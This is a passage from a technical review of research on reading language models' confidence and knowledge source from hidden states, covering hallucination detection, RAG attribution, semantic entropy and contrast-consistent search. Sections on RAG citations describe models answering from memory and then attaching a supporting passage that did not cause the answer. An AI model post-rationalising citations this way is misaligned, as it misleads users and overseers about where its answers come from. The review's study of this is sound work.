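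Dropping the ambiguous cases made the task easier, though. With a single boundary at 1 bit, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%. Ahdritz and colleagues write that the classifiers still miss too many cases on realistic data, where the classes are unbalanced.

They also tried a test that needs no labels, in which they put a completed sentence, such as "Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden", in front of the original prompt and ran the small model again. If the uncertainty is epistemic, the model should copy the hint and its entropy should drop. If many continuations are acceptable, the hint should have less effect. For LLaMA 7B, the test had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the original entropy. It failed on the Pythia models, which tended to repeat the hint in either case.

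The labels record whether a larger model is certain, not whether it is right, so a misconception that both models had learned would count as knowable. The method also considers only tokens at which the small model is uncertain, so it cannot identify that model's confident errors.

### Recall or truth

The main objection to reading confidence from hidden states is based on confident errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true.

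Barack Obama's name often occurs near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use that association to complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" correctly, but the same association can lead it to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is false. Cheang and colleagues call the second answer an associated hallucination. If the model has no stored information about a Brenda Johnston and gives "Portland" as her birthplace, the answer is an unassociated hallucination.

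They separated the two kinds of error by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how far the next-token distribution moved. They classed an error as associated if the distribution moved more than it did for the average correct answer. LLaMA-3-8B completed 12,293 prompts, giving 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Associated hallucinations resemble correct answers because the same process produces both. Early layers add what the model has learned about the subject to the hidden states of its name, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and later layers extract an answer. Corrupting the hidden states along this route changed associated hallucinations and correct answers about equally, and unassociated hallucinations much less. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between last-token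 states (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) had dropped to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but was still about 0.5 among unassociated ones. In the unassociated cases, little information about the subject had reached the last token, so its hidden states mostly reflected the shared wording of the prompts.

Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B were:

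| What the detector used | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Last token's hidden state, last layer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The pattern was similar for Mistral 7B. Popularity, measured by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page, does not depend on the answer, yet it detected unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the hidden states did.

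A single AUROC can hide this weakness. AUROC is an average over pairs, so its value on a mixture of errors is the weighted average of its values on each kind. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of LLaMA's errors, so a detector with the last-token figures of 0.69 and 0.93 would score 0.89 overall. If half the errors were associated, it would score 0.81.

The mix of answers depends on how popular the subject is. For the least popular subjects, 1% of all answers were associated hallucinations, 94% were unassociated ones and 5% were correct. For the most popular, the figures were 14%, 34% and 52%. Suppose a signal could detect every unassociated hallucination but couldn't distinguish associated ones from correct answers. On the most popular subjects, it couldn't separate 66 of every 100 answers, and 52 of those would be correct, so the best calibrated score for all 66 would be 0.79. That score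 would be accurate on average, but no threshold could remove the 14 errors without also removing the correct answers.

Fine-tuning had the same limit. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse on unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new cases of that kind but only 28% of associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had been answering correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, the refusal rate for those rose only to 33%.

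*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a more general explanation for such results. A model's late hidden states must encode whether it will refuse, because the model itself determines that, but a model need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that also depends on the world. In that paper, hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. These gains vary by task. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found AUROC gains of between 0.0016 and 0.0596 over an output-side baseline.

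### Whether uncertainty has its own parts

If confidence comes from recall, interfering with recall should change both the answer and the confidence. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SCIURus* on eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They trained a P(IK) probe on each model's last layer, using 32 sampled answers per question, then intervened in the model in two ways.

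The first was causal tracing, in which they ran a question normally, then again with the vectors for the subject's name set to zero. They repeated the zeroed run, each time restoring the normal hidden state at one layer and token. If the idea of shared parts is right, a restoration that brings the correct answer's probability halfway back to normal should also bring the probe's score halfway back. In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in the answer's probability.

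The second was ablation, in which Teplica and colleagues set the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time to zero to see what depended on it. Layers that mattered for accuracy tended to matter for the probe too. The match was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, although the median share of variance explained was only 0.33. When they removed random groups of layers instead, the correlation was significant in all but one case.

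They conclude that the parts are largely but not entirely the same. The evidence is fairly coarse, because two separate computations inside one layer would count as shared. Removing an early layer can also damage the model's language in general, which would affect both accuracy and confidence even if they were unrelated.

Teplica and colleagues also excluded from causal tracing any question for which the correct answer's probability was 5% or less, since there was no correct recall to trace. This left out questions that the model got wrong while the probe's score was high, such as what instrument Terence Blanchard plays. The researchers suggest that in such cases the probe may track the pathway that produces the wrong answer, as Cheang and colleagues' account would predict.

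### Evidence for more than recall

Cheang and colleagues' results are consistent with some signal of truth in the hidden states. On associated hallucinations, token probability was no better than chance, while the last token's hidden state reached 0.69. They read that state only at the last layer, which can be a poor choice, as it was for LLaVA-1.5. Their definition of these hallucinations also makes the task hard, because it selects errors that depend on the subject even more than the average correct answer does.

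Comparing two answers to the same question is a more direct test, because it holds the subject's popularity and the question's difficulty constant. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) gave a model each question with a correct answer and with a hallucinated one, and found that the change in the hidden state from question to answer carried information about whether the answer was true. Kirin found that early in a model's reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

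In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of correct and wrong answers to 50 questions. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the correct answer, and then averaged the differences into one vector. A new answer's score is the dot product of its hidden state with this vector. On multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge with Gemma 2 2B, the highest-scoring answer was correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the most probable answer. For detecting wrong answers, the score had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability.

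TruthfulQA is the most relevant test of the objection because its questions target common human misconceptions. A vector fitted to ARC didn't work there. A vector fitted to TruthfulQA itself picked the right answer 72% to 81% of the time, while the most probable answer was right 29% to 40% of the time. So a signal may exist for false associations too, but finding it requires a vector fitted to that kind of question. The candidate answers came with the datasets, so the vector may partly track how the wrong options are worded. These gains are also weak evidence because the paper is listed under a second title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests a much more negative conclusion.

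Models also make errors when their weights contain the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), a version of Claude chose between two candidates and, separately, answered a question about the fact that ruled each candidate in or out. In 61% of its wrong choices, it had answered both separate questions correctly. *HACK* (2025) reports that linear probes can detect errors a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge, and that the probes still work when a different style of prompt causes the error.

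On balance, a high score from a confidence probe is good evidence that the model has learned something about the subject, but much weaker evidence that its answer is true. This matters most for well-known subjects, where false associations are most common.

### Confidence before and after answering

A model's hidden states change as it works on an answer, and so does the confidence that a probe can read from them. Kale trained one set of linear probes on states from before the answer and another on states from after it. The later probes were better, but using them takes 2.2 to 2.5 times the computation because the model has to answer first. Kale therefore used a method called future confidence distillation, which trains a third predictor to imitate the later probe from the early state.

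The probe that reads the state after the answer learns from right/wrong labels and gives each training example i a probability t(i). A linear model then estimates this from the state before the answer, by minimising

Σᵢ (ĉ(i) − t(i))²

where ĉ(i) is its own estimate. The average AUROCs across the five models were:

| Questions | Before answering | Distilled | After answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
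| Logical | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Mathematical | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

Calibration improved as well. On factual questions, the calibration error was 0.161 before answering, 0.133 with distillation and 0.104 after answering.

The distilled predictor reads the same hidden states as the ordinary early probe, so it can't have gained any information about the answer. It probably benefits from a better training target. A question that the model has a 70% chance of getting right is labeled 1 or 0 in the ordinary training data, whereas the later probe might label it 0.7. The smoother target is easier to fit with few examples. The rest of the gap probably depends on what happens while the model is answering.

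Kale also reports that distillation beats an ordinary early probe with as few as 25 training examples. That comparison is uneven, because the later probe that supplied the targets was trained on the full training set. An operator with only 25 labelled answers couldn't train such a probe.

Distilled predictors also had lower calibration errors than ordinary early probes on new datasets of the same kind as their training data, and they transferred best between sets of factual questions. They did much worse when the kind of question changed, such as from factual recall to mathematics. An operator whose users ask several kinds of question would therefore need labelled answers for each kind.

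## Source: whether an answer comes from the prompt or from training

Suppose a language model is asked for the capital of Germany, and a retrieved passage in its prompt says that the capital is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the passage, which supports the answer. But almost any language model would answer "Berlin" without the passage, so the passage may have played no part in producing the answer.

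*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to distinguish support from cause. It calls a citation faithful if the cited passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A reader can check support by comparing the statement with the passage, but cause depends on what happened inside the model. If a model answers from memory and then attaches a passage that seems to fit, the citation is post-rationalised. Such a model might even cite the nightlife passage because it contains the word "Berlin".

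*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar distinction. A corroborative attribution is equally valid whichever model wrote the sentence, while a contributive attribution depends on the model that wrote it. Brink and colleagues use "contributive attribution" for what a source signal estimates.

Post-rationalised citations seem to be common. Wallat and colleagues found them in up to 57% of cases, although Abbas and colleagues point out that this figure comes from a condition designed to provoke them. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers didn't reduce the rate, which is unsurprising because the reward doesn't depend on which source the answer came from.

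### The training document as the source

"Source" can also mean the speaker or passage in the prompt that a claim came from, or the training document from which the model learned a fact. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) studied training documents in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They trained the model itself to write the document's identifier after its answer, without an auxiliary network.

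Researchers trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama on 100,000 documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier built from the surnames in it, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions and give identifiers for half of the documents, and tested it on the other half. In the best variant, which repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly. For 47.3% of those correct answers, its first choice of identifier was also right.

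Putting the identifier only once, at the start or end of each document, mostly failed. Putting it at the end worked if the model also learned to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. Repeating the identifier made the training text about 80% longer and did more harm to the model's general language ability. Each invented fact also occurred in only one document, so the document that supported an answer was the one the model had learned it from. On the web, thousands of pages may state the same fact, so a page that supports an answer may not be where the model learned it.

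### Probes trained on conflicts

When the prompt contradicts the model's memory, the answer itself reveals its source. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, used this to label training data for probes:

1. They asked a model to complete a fact and recorded its answer as parametric knowledge, even if it was false.
2. They chose three alternatives of the same type to which the model gave very low probabilities.
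3. They stated one of these as a fact and asked for the completion again, as in "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft. Goodreads is owned by".
4. If the model repeated the alternative, they labelled the case as context. If it gave its original answer, they labelled it as memory. They discarded everything else.

Phi-1.5, a small model, completed the Goodreads prompt with "Amazon", so that case counts as memory. The linear probes read the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer at several tokens. Tighidet and colleagues trained them on seven groups of relations, such as geography or religion, and tested them on the eighth. The best accuracy was 87%, compared with 50% by chance, for Pythia-1.4B at layer 15 and the last token of the relation in the query.

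The probes also beat chance at the false object ("Microsoft" in the example), which comes before the query. The model hasn't begun to answer at that point, so the probes must be detecting something that predicts whether it will later answer from memory or follow the prompt. That may be how familiar the subject is, because subjects tended to appear more often in a large collection of training text when the models answered from memory than when they followed the prompt.

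As a control, Tighidet and colleagues trained probes on the first token of the prompt, and these scored about 50%. This doesn't rule out familiarity as an explanation, because the first token of "Harney County" cannot carry information about the whole name. The results are also somewhat noisy. Each model had only about 2,000 balanced prompts, and accuracy varied across samples drawn from the larger class, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points.

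Brink and colleagues object to the design. In a conflict, both sources are available and disagree, so a probe may learn to predict which one the model will use, which is a different task from identifying the source of an ordinary answer. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), such conflicts are also rare in the passages that real systems retrieve.

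### AttriWiki: one source at a time

Brink and colleagues built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which only one source can supply the answer. They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, pick up to three names from each. Without showing the passage to the model under study, they then asked it for each name in three ways and counted the name as known if any reply was correct.

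If the name was known, the researchers deleted every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it was unknown, they left it in and deleted a different name, so that a deletion wouldn't reveal the example's class. GPT-4o mini then added an unfinished sentence, such as "The [description] is called", for the model to complete. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

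The probes read either the first generated token or the last token of the name. The table shows their macro-F1 on pages that weren't in their training data. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. F1 combines precision (the share of cases assigned to a class that belong to it) with recall (the share of cases in the class that the probe finds).

| Probe | First generated token | Last token of the name |
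|---|---|---|
| Linear, final layer only | 0.835–0.844 | 0.854–0.904 |
| Linear, weighted average of layers | 0.912–0.922 | 0.935–0.958 |
| MLP, weighted average of layers | 0.922–0.933 | 0.949–0.961 |

Brink and colleagues checked for shortcuts by training a bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts and ignores most of the word order, on the passages alone. It scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording provides some information about the source, but far from enough to identify it reliably. Phrases such as "born in" were more typical of contextual examples, while broad words such as "countries" were more typical of parametric ones.

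This baseline was not given the answers, so it could not use a stronger shortcut, which is to check whether the model's answer appears in the prompt. In AttriWiki, the correct name appears in the prompt of every contextual example and no parametric one, so this check would separate the two classes almost perfectly whenever the answer was right. The classes also differ in prior knowledge, since the model learned the name in training for parametric examples but not for contextual ones. A high score on AttriWiki alone cannot show which of these differences the probe detects.

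The tests on other data help to separate them. All of these tests used the linear probe with averaged layers, applied at the first generated token. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and WebQuestions is a set of factual questions without passages.

| Test questions | Model can answer unaided | Answer visible in a passage | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, unknown facts | no | yes | context in 92% to 99.6% |
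| WebQuestions | assumed | no | memory in 95.5% to 99.6% |
| SQuAD, known facts, random paragraph | yes | no | memory in 92% |
| SQuAD, known facts, right paragraph | yes | yes | context in 87.1% |

The random paragraphs show that the probe isn't simply detecting whether a passage is present, and the last row shows that it isn't simply detecting whether the model knows the fact. Brink and colleagues conclude from the last row that models mostly use the passage when they could answer from either source. But nobody has an independent label for the source of those answers. In all four rows, the probe's usual classification matches whether the answer is visible in the prompt, so a probe that detected only that would produce the same table.

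The decoy test is more informative. It puts the correct answer into the prompt in an unrelated paragraph. On Llama 3.1 8B, the only model the paper reports this for, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.724 and the MLP's to 0.541. The MLP had apparently learned little more than to detect whether the answer appeared in the prompt. The linear probe had learned something else as well, though it still lost much of its accuracy. Brink and colleagues didn't check that every paragraph was irrelevant, and seeing the word may have influenced some of the language model's answers, so a few of the probe's apparent errors could be correct.

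They also ran the linear probe on Tighidet and colleagues' conflict prompts without retraining it. Every one of these prompts contains a possible answer, so the probe has to detect whether the model is about to repeat it, not just whether one is present. Its macro-F1 was 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for probes trained on conflict prompts. This is the best evidence that AttriWiki's probes detect something about the answer the model is forming. But performance depended on the subject matter. On questions about companies and products, which AttriWiki hardly covers, the probe for Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 for the one trained on conflict prompts.

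### Replacing a value and asking again

AttriWiki assigns a source by removing the alternative. Abbas and colleagues' substitution test leaves both sources available, replaces a value throughout the passages and checks whether the answer follows. They gave six models 800 questions with five retrieved passages each. The shares of answers that came from memory, among those the test could decide, were:

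| Model | From memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% |

In one case, the edited passages gave 1952 as the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit*. Qwen2.5 7B answered 1977, the true year, but cited three of the passages. In another, the same model followed the edit and dated the first iPhone to 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the date was false. In the four largest models, at least 89% of the answers from memory had citations, about the same as for answers from the passages.

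The rates depend on how far the replacement is from the truth, as the change to 1899 in the Thompson question suggested. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 4.6% when the replacement date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at the default of 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, so the smallest change gives the fairest estimate of how often a model answers from memory instead of the passage. An early version of the test left the original value in passage titles. The rate for Qwen2.5 7B in that version was 18.7%, because some answers counted as memory could have come from a title.

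In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave the planted value but added that the source seemed wrong. The test counts these answers as contextual, but human annotators often disagreed with that label. In a sample from this model, their majority verdict matched 82.8% of the test's labels, and most of the mismatches were answers of this kind.

Citation checks usually rely on entailment models, which judge whether one text supports another. These can check an answer without asking the model again, but they detected answers from memory with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.55, close to chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model picking a passage that agrees with its answer when it answers from memory. This explanation is sound for ordinary retrieval, where even a perfect entailment model couldn't tell whether an answer came from memory or the passage when the two agree.

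It doesn't explain the measured AUROCs, though, because the substitution had removed the true value from every passage. For Qwen2.5 7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the value they gave, whereas 96.5% of cited answers from context did. A text search for that value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The chance-level AUROCs mainly show that these entailment models fail to detect changed dates.

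Abbas and colleagues also tested signals from the model's token probabilities. The entropies below are those of the next-token distribution at the disputed value.

| Signal | AUROC for detecting memory |
|---|---|
| Change in entropy when the passages are removed | 0.70–0.88 |
| Entropy without the passages | 0.61–0.83 |
| Largest effect of removing a single passage | 0.54–0.67 |
| Entropy with the passages present | 0.46–0.58 |

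The last row leaves out the smallest model, which gave only six answers from memory. When the prompt includes a passage containing the value, the model is confident about it in either case, so the difference disappears. All the useful information came from running the model without the passages. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a detector reading the model's state while it answers is "reading the wrong quantity".

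Even the best of these signals measures what the model knew rather than what it used. Of the 220 claims whose value Qwen2.5 7B could produce without a passage, 29 came from memory, compared with 6 of the 205 whose value it couldn't produce. A score that recorded only whether the model knew the value would therefore have an AUROC of 0.67, even though 191 of the 220 known values followed the passage when it changed. Among the known claims alone, the AUROC of the change in entropy fell from 0.776 to 0.651. Flagging claims with this signal didn't make the citations more honest overall.

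### Can hidden states show what the model used?

Brink and colleagues' probes work well while the passage is in the prompt, but Abbas and colleagues say there is nothing useful to read in that case. Both sets of measurements could be right, because Abbas and colleagues tested only output probabilities and list hidden states among the things they did not test. Entropy reduces the final hidden state to a single number, which could lose information about the source that is present in the thousands of numbers in a hidden state or in earlier layers.

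AttriWiki's labelled examples never pair a fact the model knows with a passage that agrees, which is the case where the source is hardest to identify. This case makes up about half the claims in Abbas and colleagues' data for Qwen2.5 7B. Tighidet and colleagues' conflict examples do include facts the model knows, but the passage always contradicts them.

Some evidence favours using the middle layers. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) found that when the prompt included a relevant document, the hidden states moved in later layers towards those produced without a document. A similar shift may explain why Brink and colleagues' final-layer probes did worse, and why the layer weights peaked between layers 14 and 21 in models of 28 or 32 layers. If later layers partly erase the difference, a test of output probabilities would not detect it.

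In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared hidden states with and without a passage in nine models. Their classifiers had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best baselines based on the passage's likelihood. But the label was whether the passage had been in the training data, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have recalled such a passage without necessarily having done so. The passages in the two classes also came from different years, so the classifiers may partly have detected the passages' age. The signal collapsed on a second benchmark.

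Most of these results are correlations, but Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) intervened directly in the hidden states in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* Qwen2.5 7B followed a false claim about 90% of the time when it was presented with authority ("The grass is definitely purple") and 14% of the time when the same claim was presented as an unverified rumour. Using only prompts in which context and memory agreed, they then found a direction in the hidden states that separated the two kinds of wording.

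In conflicting prompts, the researchers swapped only the component along this direction between the two versions, at eight layers. On average, a swap moved how often the model followed the claim 34% of the way towards the other version's rate in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. The paper reports 68%, 56% and 30% because it adds the effects of swapping each way. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect. So while the context is in the prompt, hidden states contain information that influences the choice of source. This information reflects one influence on the choice and doesn't record which source the model used.

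Shih and colleagues also found that a signal can be readable but have little influence on the model's output. A direction learned from questions about US states separated high from low authority on questions about countries, and vice versa, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But intervening along the direction at any single layer changed the choice of source by less than 4 percentage points. A source probe could also be reading a signal that has little influence.

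Much of a "source direction" may reflect only the presence of a passage in the prompt, although a conflict between the passage and the model's memory also contributes. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) compared hidden states from prompts without a passage to those from prompts with a conflicting, agreeing or irrelevant one. The three directions were similar, with cosine similarities of 0.875 to 0.899. On one dataset, steering along the conflict direction raised the share of answers from memory from 15.9% to 86.5%, while steering along either of the other two raised it to between 72% and 74%.

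An experiment that combines the two main designs could settle the question. It would add agreeing passages to known claims, save the hidden states while the model answers, and label the answers with the substitution test, using small changes to the value. Every answer would be both known to the model and visible in the prompt, so neither property could help a probe. If the probe's AUROC stayed near 0.5, the success of AttriWiki's probes would be mostly due to those two properties. If it clearly beat the 0.651 that the change in entropy reached on known claims, hidden states would contain information about use of the passage that the output lacks. The experiment would have to be fairly large, since collecting 300 answers from memory would take about 2,300 known claims at the rate found for Qwen2.5 7B.

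Its labels would still only record what the model does after the edit, and a model might take a date from the original passage but not from the edited one. Memory and the passage may also both contribute to the same word, which a label with two values can't express. Until such a test exists, an output of "context" from a current probe is most believable when the model couldn't have answered without the passage, and is weak evidence when it could have answered from memory.

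### Whether a passage helps

An operator may care less about which source the model used than about whether the passage made the answer better. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, define the benefit of a passage as

gain = log P(correct answer | question, passage) − log P(correct answer | question)

A positive gain means that the passage made the correct answer more probable. Nobody can calculate this in use, because it requires the correct answer, so Liu and colleagues built a substitute from the model's internal states:

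score = context score − λ · memory score

The context score measures the similarity between the final hidden states of the answer's tokens and the parts of the passage that received the most attention. The memory score measures how much the feed-forward networks, which earlier research links to stored facts, change the next-token distribution at each layer. The constant λ puts the two scores on the same scale.

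They tested the score on trivia questions with three kinds of passage. One contained the correct answer, one was the same passage with a wrong answer substituted, and one came from an unrelated question. Llama 3 8B answered 71% of the questions correctly without a passage, 89% with the correct one, 58% with the unrelated one and 36% with the altered one.

Averaged over four models, the score was higher for the correct passage than for the altered one in 79.2% of cases, and higher than for the unrelated one in 84.3%. When Liu and colleagues instead asked the models for their confidence with and without each passage, the correct passage did better than the altered one in only about 20% of cases. Ties count as failures, so this doesn't mean that the altered passage usually did better. Asking distinguished the correct passage from the unrelated one in 79% of cases when the prompt left out the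 model's own answer.

The 79.2% comes from comparing two versions of a passage for the same question. An operator usually has only one version and would need a threshold that works across questions, which is harder. The score may also reflect a conflict between the passage and what the model learned in training, since planted errors often create one. If so, it could fail on errors about facts the model never learned.

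## Consistency: agreement between samples, statements and layers

To train a confidence probe, someone has to mark answers right or wrong, and to train a source probe, someone has to control what the model can read. A consistency signal can often do without such labels, because it compares a model's answers or hidden states with each other. Three different measurements share the name:

- Agreement between samples is the extent to which a model's answers mean the same thing when it answers one question several times.
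- Agreement between statements is the extent to which the probabilities of logically related statements fit together. For example, those of a statement and its negation should add up to one.
- Agreement within the network is the extent to which a model's layers favour the same output, or its hidden states change smoothly from one token to the next.

### Agreement between samples

The share of samples that match the majority answer ignores how the others are spread. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, takes all of them into account:

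H = −Σₖ p(k) · log₂ p(k)

Here p(k) is the share of samples with meaning k. A second language model sorts the samples into groups, and two answers have the same meaning if each entails the other. Suppose a model answers the question about Frank Thompson Jr. ten times:

| Meaning | Wordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | "1975" (3), "In 1975" (2), "He became chairman in 1975" (1) | 0.6 |
| 1976 | "1976" (2), "It was 1976" (1) | 0.3 |
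| 1977 | "1977" (1) | 0.1 |

The semantic entropy is 1.3 bits. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 2.4 bits, and the extra 1.1 bits are uncertainty about phrasing. For ten answers, semantic entropy ranges from 0 bits when they all share one meaning to 3.3 bits when each has a different meaning.

Grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998" when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the answers fell into separate groups and the model looked uncertain. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of uncertainty, since a meaning with a probability of 5% is missing from them about 60% of the time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*,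 both from 2025, study ways to make the estimates more accurate and obtain them with less computation.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the final hidden state. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues limit their claim to confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

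Sampling ten answers is expensive, so Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict the result from a single run:

1. They had the model answer each question once and saved a hidden state from the last token of the prompt or of the answer.
2. They sampled ten more answers and calculated the semantic entropy.
3. They chose the threshold that divided the entropies into the two most compact groups, and labelled each question "high" or "low".
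4. They trained the probe to predict this label from the saved hidden state.

None of these steps requires a correct answer. The probes predicted the label with AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, and they did nearly as well before the model started to answer. Some of the highest values came from biomedical questions, where the probe could do well by recognising yes/no questions, which allow few different answers. A stronger test added a helpful passage to trivia questions. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell by almost three quarters. The probe's entropy scores fell too, although its training data contained no passages.

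The entropy probes and probes trained on correctness detected wrong answers about equally well on familiar datasets. On new ones, the entropy probes' AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read because, unlike correctness, it is a property of the model alone. The probes still did worse than sampling ten answers.

Semantic entropy, like P(IK), gives one value per question, so it can't help choose between answers. In the example, "1975" and "1977" both get 1.3 bits. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) instead trains a predictor to estimate the probability of each meaning, which would be 0.6 for "1975" and 0.1 for "1977".

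Other recent work extends the probes beyond short factual answers. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) applies them to code and groups programs by what they do when they run. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) trains them on a model that searches the web. In that setting, high entropy may come from poor or conflicting search results rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

Sampling can expose more errors when the model often comes close to the right answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined the token at which a model commits to an answer. Across nine models, the model gave the correct concept a probability of at least 0.2 at that token in 16% to 47% of hallucinated outputs. At a probability of 0.2, ten samples would include the correct branch at least once 89% of the time, so most of these errors should show up as disagreement between samples.

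### Agreement between statements

Repeating a question tests only one wording. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a wrong answer a semantic illusion if the model can correctly answer the same question or an equivalent one. Comparing related statements can reveal such errors even when the samples for one wording all agree.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) applies this idea to hidden states. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, the 2022 paper on finding a direction without labels. They completed each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and saved the last token's hidden state each time. From every "Yes" state they subtracted the average "Yes" state, and likewise for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. They then trained a linear probe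 to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises indifference:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
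| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows have the same loss but opposite meanings, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction is "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test set, which uses a small amount of label information.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When prompts began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The hidden states apparently still distinguished right answers from wrong ones when the output had become less reliable.

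Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS loss. The argument for CCS had been that few features other than truth would satisfy it. Suppose a random half of the prompts in a set of film reviews contain the word "Banana" and the other half contain "Shed". A probe could give the "positive" version a probability of 1 and the "negative" version 0 whenever the prompt contains "Banana", and do the reverse for "Shed". Each pair of probabilities adds up to one and neither is near 0.5, so the loss is zero even though the probe's answers are unrelated to the reviews.

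The theorem shows that such probes can exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. Experiments with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, showed that training does find them. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added to the reviews, accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes predicted the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt said whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may not have represented an opinion at all, since they could have made the same predictions by checking whether the last word matched the one attributed to Alice.

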